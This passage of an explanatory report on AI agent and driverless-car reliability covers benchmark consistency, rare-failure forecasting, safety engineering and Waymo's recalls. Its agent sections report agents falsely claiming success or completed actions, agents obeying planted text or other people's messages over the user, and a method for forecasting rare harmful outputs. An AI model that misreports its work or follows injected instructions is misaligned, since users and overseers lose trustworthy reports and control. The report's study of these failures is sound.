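Between the first and last rows, accuracy rises almost fivefold and overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85. Most of that gain comes from predictability, and some of it may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always states 90 per cent confidence has a Brier score (here, higher is better) of 0.32 if it solves a sixth of its tasks and 0.83 if it solves four fifths, although its confidence is uninformative in both cases. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

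Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool faults well, but rewording the instructions lowered some agents' accuracy considerably. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

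These results cover only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. The measurements also had to be corrected. In the first version, from February 2026, a faulty formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. The corrected outcome-consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The post *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, had given a range of 30 to 75 per cent for a slightly different set of models.

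The same post points out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend stayed linear, agents would reach full reliability in three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

### Measurements from late 2026

Newer models are much more capable, but they still give different results on repeated runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, five times each. Engineers wrote the tasks for the study, and the researchers kept those that were hard for current models. The median solution changes 471 lines of code. A hidden grader awards partial credit, but "solved" in the table means full credit.

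| Model | Average score | Average of best run in five | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 80.9% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 71.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 66.7% | 25 | 1 |

Opus can solve more of the tasks, but Astra is more likely to solve a given task every time. The average scores do not show this difference. Across the five rounds of testing, Fable 5.1 had the most stable average of all seven models, yet its scores on individual tasks varied the most. This can happen because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 100 tasks.

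The best models are far more consistent on easier work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions. The researchers ran each version six times and used the results to estimate the probability of answering all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but their estimated probability of getting all 16 right averaged only 85.8 per cent.

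If each answer had independently had a 97 per cent chance of being right, the figure would have been about 61 per cent. Failures were therefore concentrated in certain questions, so these models resemble agent A more than agent B. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

These scores understate how well the models handle simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People without a calculator or other aids answered 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly on a single attempt. Nobody measured whether the same person would answer 16 times without a mistake.

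Both tests kept the agent's surroundings orderly. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added everyday hazards to 618 tasks in a simulated set of apps. They used four kinds:

- a message from someone else that contradicts the user's instructions
- text planted in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated
- a suggestion to make changes in an app that the task does not involve
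- an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action, such as a payment, went through.

When every hazard that fitted a task was added to it, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent. Messages from other people lowered the strongest models' pass rates most, and these models often obeyed the messages over the user. The user's instruction and the correct result were the same with and without the hazards, so the fall shows how much a benchmark score can depend on the absence of hazards. Real tasks seldom contain every hazard at once, so 31.3 per cent is not an estimate of everyday performance.

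### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A company that releases a model to millions of people also has to consider failures that may never appear in its tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries would fail three million times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful answer even if it never does so in the test. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

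1. Calculate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

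The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large or small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives an approximately straight line.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. After testing only 1,000 queries, the company would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 has about a 1.7 per cent chance of producing the harmful answer.

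Small probabilities also add up across queries, so the overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the harmful answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

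The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a company that a problem is likely, but not to certify that a model is safe. They assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which can fail when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. The sample may also be too small for its ten highest scores to show how the extreme tail behaves. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for use up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot predict a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

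### Why a general-purpose model is harder than a car

Safety engineers normally divide the operational design domain into scenarios, list the hazards in each, and estimate how likely and how serious each harm is. They then design the system to meet an acceptable level of risk and check that it does. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway.

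He listed several reasons why this process is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI. These systems have no defined operational design domain, except in narrow applications. The range of possible harms is also very wide. A car can hit something or leave the road, but a general model might give bad medical advice, delete files or help a criminal. The technology changes so often that a list of uses and hazards soon goes out of date. Finally, the companies and regulators that should notice and correct new dangers are poorly prepared, and competition between countries makes their work harder.

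Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. This definition has no clear meaning for an agent without a specified domain. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it requires a definition of failure, a description of how often each kind of demand occurs, and stated operating conditions. An agent that browses the web has none of these. It may also reach the right result unsafely, for example by changing a customer's booking without checking who is asking.

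*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) concludes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Testers could still estimate an average error rate from a random sample, but only if they had a stable distribution of inputs to sample from. Navaie compares this to medicine, where trials cannot include every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more trustworthy.

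A company can avoid part of the problem by narrowing an agent's job. An agent that handles only refunds for one airline has a known set of tools, written policies and a limited range of requests. Engineers could divide that job into scenarios much as they do for a lorry, although customers would still phrase their requests in unexpected ways.

### Better models, retries and checks

Agents may be useful without a guarantee, since better models, repeated attempts and checks on the results can all reduce failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But they think that in high-stakes autonomous work, consistency stops mattering only once accuracy reaches 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

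Kelly and colleagues' results give more support to the case for better models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families with all 16 answers correct ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent, although every model solved at least 98.5 per cent of families at least once. The stronger models were far more dependable on these elementary questions. This is compatible with the Princeton results, because pass^*k* rises automatically with accuracy, while outcome consistency gives a model as much credit for failing every time as for succeeding every time.

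Retrying helps most when failures vary from run to run and the user has a good check. With a perfect check, five attempts raise agent B's success rate from 80 to 99.97 per cent, but they do nothing for agent A. If the check accepts every good result and a share *f* of bad ones, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

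With agent B and a check that passes one bad result in ten, 2.4 per cent of accepted results are wrong. Only a better agent or a better check can reduce this share, because further attempts leave it unchanged. Retrying can even do harm on the 20 tasks that agent A never solves, because a user who keeps trying until the check accepts something will end up with a wrong result.

An agent's own report is a poor check on its work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with ten models in the coding program Claude Code. Three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. In Lia and Dipta's tests, agents falsely claimed to have succeeded or taken an action in 27.4 per cent of runs without the hazards and 61.4 per cent of runs with them.

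Programming offers better checks because a user can run the code. Choosing the best of five attempts raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score in Vrdoljak and colleagues' test by almost 14 points. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because the best attempt was chosen using the hidden grader and users have only their own tests. Formal proofs offer even better checks because a machine can verify them. Imperfect agents are also suited to producing drafts and suggestions that a competent person reviews before use, which helps explain why so many programmers adopted coding assistants.

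The evidence is much weaker for payments, deletions and messages, which take effect before anyone can compare several attempts. Retrying also fails when the surroundings cause the same mistake each time. Lia and Dipta gave 13 models four attempts at the tasks with hazards. For 12 of them, even the best of the four attempts did worse than a single attempt without hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 44 per cent with four attempts when there were hazards, and 93 per cent with one attempt when there were no hazards.

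For actions like these, a company can put a small, verifiable program between the agent and its tools. Rabanser and colleagues list this approach as a subject for further research. An airline's payment software could reject any refund larger than the ticket price. Engineers could prove that such a rule always holds, but the rule would not stop the agent from refunding a customer who was not entitled to a refund.

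## Driverless taxis: a good average record and repeated specific failures

A driverless taxi has a much narrower job than a general-purpose agent because it works only on certain roads in certain cities. Alphabet's Waymo runs them in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Their worst-case reliability is how well they perform in the worst scenario within their operational design domain, the conditions they are designed to drive in.

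### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
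| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The improvement is uneven. Rear-end collisions fell by only half and account for about half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

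Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so they weight each district by Waymo's mileage there. They also adjust for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises the benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74 per cent lower than the benchmark without this adjustment.

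Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles both for its own cars and for human drivers.

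Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Outsiders can check the results, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes, and Waymo publishes the data behind its figures. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

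Some differences between the two groups remain. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, but this cannot explain the fall in airbag crashes, since airbags inflate in an empty car too. The choice of benchmark alone is very unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

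But the comparison covers only ordinary streets, and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. It doesn't count a car driving past a school bus while a child is crossing the road, unless the car hits someone.

### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used national rates for human drivers to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety.

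| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The distances without a failure follow from the 3/*n* rule. The last column allows for failures during the test. If *H* is the human rate per mile and *L* is the cars' lower rate, then

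miles needed = *L* × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − *L*)]²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements need longer tests, and showing a death rate only 5 per cent below the human one would take 215 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the table. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

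Waymo put its cars into service without such proof and accumulated the miles while carrying paying passengers. It now has enough miles to establish that its cars reduce injuries on the streets it uses, especially as the improvement is far larger than 20 per cent. It does not yet have enough to establish whether they reduce deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo's cars had caused none, its mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles in the table. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths, and includes them in the category of serious injury or worse.

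If the cars halved the death rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would need another four years to reach that total. The estimate is rough because the formula is less accurate with only a handful of deaths.

A company would also need about 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses, all without a violation, to show by the 3/*n* rule that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. Miles driven without encountering a stopped school bus would not count toward this total.

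### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, when they approach a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign swung out from the side. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round such a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

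According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars, when stopped or stopping for a school bus, sometimes set off before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo finished installing new software to fix the defect on 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a formal recall, which is an official notice of a defect and its remedy.

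Austin's schools reported further violations on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the regulator keeps the total confidential.

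This suggests that the update worked poorly but does not prove that it had no effect. The fleet was growing, and more people may have reported violations once the problem was in the news. To compare the rates before and after the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

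### Closed lanes and hand signals

Another defect appeared on freeways in the spring of 2026. The Washington Times (2026) describes 13 cases from a regulatory filing. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the Bay Area, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition would correct only the first, because software that recognises a closed lane could still rank it as the safer choice.

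Waymo recalled the cars in June. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the regulator's data. But the cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three of these cars drove into roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic.

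California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order covered only California, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway trips in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

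On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, but it had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so for now its cars stay off freeways. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, because some cars had not stayed stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had already corrected this fault when it filed the recall.

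The filings give several different numbers of vehicles:

| Filing | Defect | Generation of driving system | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Fifth | 3,067 |
| Recall, May 2026 | Driving into flooded lanes | Fifth and sixth | 3,791 |
| Recall, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Fifth | 3,871 |
| Recall query, November 2026 | Passing stopped school buses | Not stated | 2,895 |
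| Two recalls, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; hand signals | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 each |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that Waymo owns all the cars and counts those that can drive without a human and run the affected software. Each filing covers a particular defect at a particular date, so the totals differ, and they mostly rise because the fleet was growing. Adding them together would count many cars several times. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it examines, possibly because Waymo had retired some. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a news report that gives 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that is the June figure.

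### The remote agent who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident of 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video and other evidence. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

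Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance. While it waited, a fourth human driver went past. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

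The software had done much of what Dietterich asked for in 2016. It stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help from a person, but the person's mistake undid this caution. Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and software have to be reliable in combination, because the mistakes of the organisation that runs an AI system become the system's mistakes. Suppose a car requests help at one stopped bus in ten, the agents answer one such request in 100 wrongly, and the car follows every wrong answer. It will then pass one stopped bus in 1,000 illegally, even if the software handles all the others perfectly.

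Dietterich proposed that an AI system should monitor its human team's behaviour for anomalies as well as its own. In Austin this could have meant checking the agent's answer against the camera images and asking a second person if the two conflicted, a simple form of redundancy. He also suggested that the system should keep track of what each operator is good at and route questions accordingly. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Such an audit can assess training and procedures, but it cannot guarantee that every answer is correct.

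### High-reliability organisations

Dietterich drew on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow had argued that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded by studying nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. They called the successful ones high-reliability organisations, and found that these had five traits in common:

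| Trait | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Assumes that unknown kinds of failure exist, encourages people to report mistakes, and treats a long period without failures as a sign of poor vigilance |
| Reluctance to simplify | Brings in people with different training so that they can offer several explanations of an event |
| Sensitivity to operations | Always has a small group who know the current state of the system and check whether its behaviour makes sense |
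| Commitment to resilience | Practises dealing with surprises, including by forming new teams at short notice |
| Under-specified structure | Lets anyone raise an alarm and stop operations, and spreads news of problems widely instead of along a fixed chain |

The US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use AI in a risky setting if the organisation around it cannot become this reliable. His example was the South Wales police's face recognition system, which found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants over 15 events but raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm could use such a system safely, but the same software would be unsafe in the body camera of an American officer facing someone who might be armed.

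Waymo's remote agents probably fall between these two cases. A stationary car can wait for a second opinion, but it holds up other traffic, and the agent has to understand an unfamiliar street from a distance. Waymo's decision to stop freeway trips nationwide resembles the fifth trait, although it came only after California had acted and after at least 11 incidents that autumn.

High-reliability organisations also study near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but did not. Suppose a driverless car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, who escapes only by jumping aside. The software made a dangerous mistake, but the crash total is the same as if the car had stopped safely. A useful record of near misses therefore has to include who or what prevented the harm. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes videos that Waymo released of its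 own successes. In one, a car stops for a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another, a car avoids a cyclist who rides through a red light at night.

The school-bus violations are closer to the case of the pedestrian who jumps aside, because the car did not take the precautions needed to keep the children safe. The same applies to the closed lanes, where workers may have escaped injury because of where they happened to be standing. Near misses are also far more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a defect sooner. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles are too few to show a pattern. The cars drove into construction zones 13 times within six weeks, which was enough to identify one.

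### Total injuries or a limit for each danger

People who study these cars disagree about how to judge them. One side looks at the total number of injuries. By that measure, Waymo has prevented about 840 injury crashes, and every month of delay in replacing human drivers leads to more deaths. Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days when it was driving 4 million miles a week. The company also cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

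Suppose human drivers seriously injure 1,000 people a year in some region. Driverless cars could prevent 10 per cent of these injuries now, and 90 per cent after five more years of development. If the company deploys the cars now and improves them as it goes, it prevents 500 more injuries over those five years than if it waits. This assumes that early use does not slow the improvement, for example by causing an accident that turns the public against the technology.

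The opposing side holds that some failures need their own limit, however good the total is, because total injuries can fall while the danger to a particular group rises. For example, human drivers in a city might injure 1,000 people a year, including ten road workers. Driverless cars might reduce the total to 200 but injure 30 road workers, tripling the risk to that group. Those workers could reasonably object that other people's safety does not compensate them, particularly if the company knows about the defect that causes their injuries.

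Waymo's supporters can answer that children who cross the road to a bus may benefit too, since they are pedestrians and injuries to pedestrians fell by 93 per cent. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street. These are good points, but the pedestrian figure is an average over many situations, and the counts of violations do not show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more or less often than human drivers do. If they do so less often, a ban near schools could put children in more danger.

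A fleet also fails differently from a population of human drivers because its cars share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them. Dietterich had the same worry about autonomous weapons. Shared software also has an advantage, because a single update can correct every car. The freeway failures weaken this argument, since cars were entering closed lanes again little more than three months after they returned to freeways with new software.

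Waymo approves each new version of its software through a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses its crash record separately, as a check after release. Waymo's engineers list the hazards and set a standard for each, so the company already accepts that a good overall crash record is not enough to show the cars are safe.

The case for separate limits is stronger when regulators can apply them narrowly. California barred the cars from freeways but left the rest of the service running, so most of the benefit in the crash record remains. That record excludes freeways, so it gives no direct evidence that the ban will cause more injuries, although some passengers may switch to human drivers who are more dangerous. School buses are harder to avoid because they use ordinary streets. Waymo could keep its cars away from bus routes when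 children are travelling, but it would lose trips at busy times of day. Although the overall crash record is a good reason to keep the service running, it is a poor reason to tolerate a known defect in one part of it.

### The argument from 2022

Four years ago, progress on driverless cars seemed to have stalled. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) attributed this to the gap between average and worst-case performance. The post estimated that American drivers have one fatal accident per 100 million miles and make about 100 decisions a mile, which works out to one fatal error per ten billion decisions. Redwood Research's story filter failed about once in 30,000 outputs. The post predicted that AI would eventually reach the human level, but that each tenfold improvement would take about as much engineering work as the one before.

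Commenters objected to the arithmetic, arguing that a driver can correct most bad decisions with another decision, so very few of the 100 are matters of life and death. They also said that the human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers and partly reflects a century of work on safer roads and vehicles. Another commenter argued that computers were already more reliable than people on highways.

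Driverless cars have since left the testing stage. By the same count, Waymo's cars have been in one serious-injury crash per nine billion decisions, compared with one per 480 million for human drivers on the same streets. The number of decisions per mile is a guess, but it does not affect the comparison. Waymo reached this level by combining its software with detailed maps, remote helpers and a restricted set of roads, not by building a single network that never fails.

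The post was therefore too pessimistic if it meant that average safety would hold the cars back for long. It called its figure for human drivers worst-case performance, but deaths per mile is an average across easy and difficult situations. Waymo has a lower average injury rate than human drivers, but there is still too little evidence to compare deaths. The post's distinction between average and worst-case performance describes the remaining failures better. It warned of systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Waymo's failures around buses and roadworks have not been catastrophic, however, and the conditions were foreseeable.

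## The 2025 National Academies plan for safety-critical machine learning

In October 2025 the US National Academies published a plan for building learned systems around lists of situations that engineers can identify before deployment, such as stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes for a self-driving car. The plan is the fullest engineering version of the robust AI programme so far. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, and Dietterich was one of the nine other members who finished the work. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for it.

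The committee uses "safety" to mean protection from physical harm to people, property or the environment. Its examples are cars, medical robots and power grids, and it leaves out chatbots. It also sets aside cybersecurity and the role of human operators, two of the five dangers Dietterich listed in 2016. The report describes the field at the end of 2024. That date matters most for foundation models, which have improved a great deal since then and which the committee thought fell short of safety standards.

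The plan's central finding is that learned components rely on "statistical assumptions that discount rare events". The snow-blind detector had this weakness because training selected it for low average error. The committee wants components with a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. Safety engineers have reached very high standards without machine learning. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

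### What the 97 per cent measures

To show the size of the gap, the National Academies committee compares 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a common requirement of at most one error in a billion. The first figure comes from *EfficientNet*, by Tan and Le (2019). Their largest network had the right class among its five best guesses for 97.0 per cent of photographs, but its single best guess was right for only 84.3 per cent. A car has to act on one interpretation of what it sees, so the more relevant error rate is 15.7 per cent, about five times the 3.0 per cent implied by the committee's figure. But later networks have passed 90 per cent on the first guess, and many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, which a car does not need to tell apart.

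The two figures also have different units, since one is per photograph and the other is usually per hour of a whole system's operation. Butler and Finelli give a formula for converting between them. If a system may fail with probability at most *P* in *t* hours, processes *K* inputs an hour, and fails whenever one output is wrong, then

allowed error rate per input = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ (*K* × *t*)

A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours would allow it one wrong image in 36 trillion. By this measure, an error rate of 3 per cent per image is about a trillion times too high, rather than the thirty million times found by comparing 3 per cent directly with one in a billion.

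A well-designed car can tolerate a single wrong label. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the camera would produce 1,080 wrong labels an hour, but most would harm nobody, because the camera would label the next image correctly or the object would not be in the car's way.

A fairer comparison counts failures per dangerous encounter. Suppose a person appears in a lorry's path once every 1,000 hours, and the acceptable risk is Dietterich's one death in 100 million hours. If every failure to stop is fatal, the lorry may fail in only one encounter out of 100,000. A vision system that missed 3 per cent of these people would fail 3,000 times too often. This gap is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests, but still too large to rely on better training alone. The committee concludes that engineers must design systems that meet the requirement even though their learned components cannot.

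### Data for each scenario

Machine-learning projects often use data that somebody collected for another purpose. The National Academies committee wants engineers to begin with a catalogue of scenarios that covers the whole operational design domain. One scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and another might be joining an expressway in rain. The catalogue should also include any attacks the system has to withstand. For each scenario and each learned component, the work then goes roughly as follows:

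1. Collect a small sample and find out how much the inputs vary.
2. Train on larger and larger parts of it, and plot the error rate against the number of examples.
3. Extend this learning curve to the required error rate, to estimate how many examples the component needs.
4. Collect them and train the component, with a higher penalty for errors that do more harm.
5. Have a separate team measure the error rate in that scenario, using data it collected itself.

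Suppose a car company's detector misses 4 per cent of road workers at night after training on 1,000 examples, and 2 per cent after training on 10,000. If the error rate keeps halving with each tenfold increase in examples, the detector needs 10 million to reach 0.25 per cent. The company might find it cheaper to add another sensor or keep its cars away from roadworks at night. The committee treats each accuracy target as a trade-off of this kind.

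The plan sets the amount of data for each scenario by how accurate the system has to be there, rather than by how common the scenario is. This would fix the detector that fails in snow, as long as the catalogue of scenarios included snow. The committee asks for an exhaustive catalogue, which is hard to reconcile with the potato in the tailpipe, an example of why no list can cover everything that might go wrong. But the committee accepts that cars will meet new things even inside their operational design domain, and much of the rest of the plan deals with that.

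### A limit on risk for every mix

The National Academies committee defines risk in terms of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the setting where it is used. That level may be higher for a military aircraft than for the same aircraft in commercial use.

The committee wants researchers to publish data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state the harm an error could do in each. A developer would also get a range of possible mixes of scenarios, and would have to train a component that satisfies the following condition for every mix in the range:

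sum over scenarios of (share of encounters × error rate × harm per error) ≤ tolerable risk

Suppose a lorry has only two kinds of dangerous encounter:

| Scenario | Error rate | Deaths per error | Deaths per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A worker is on the road | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

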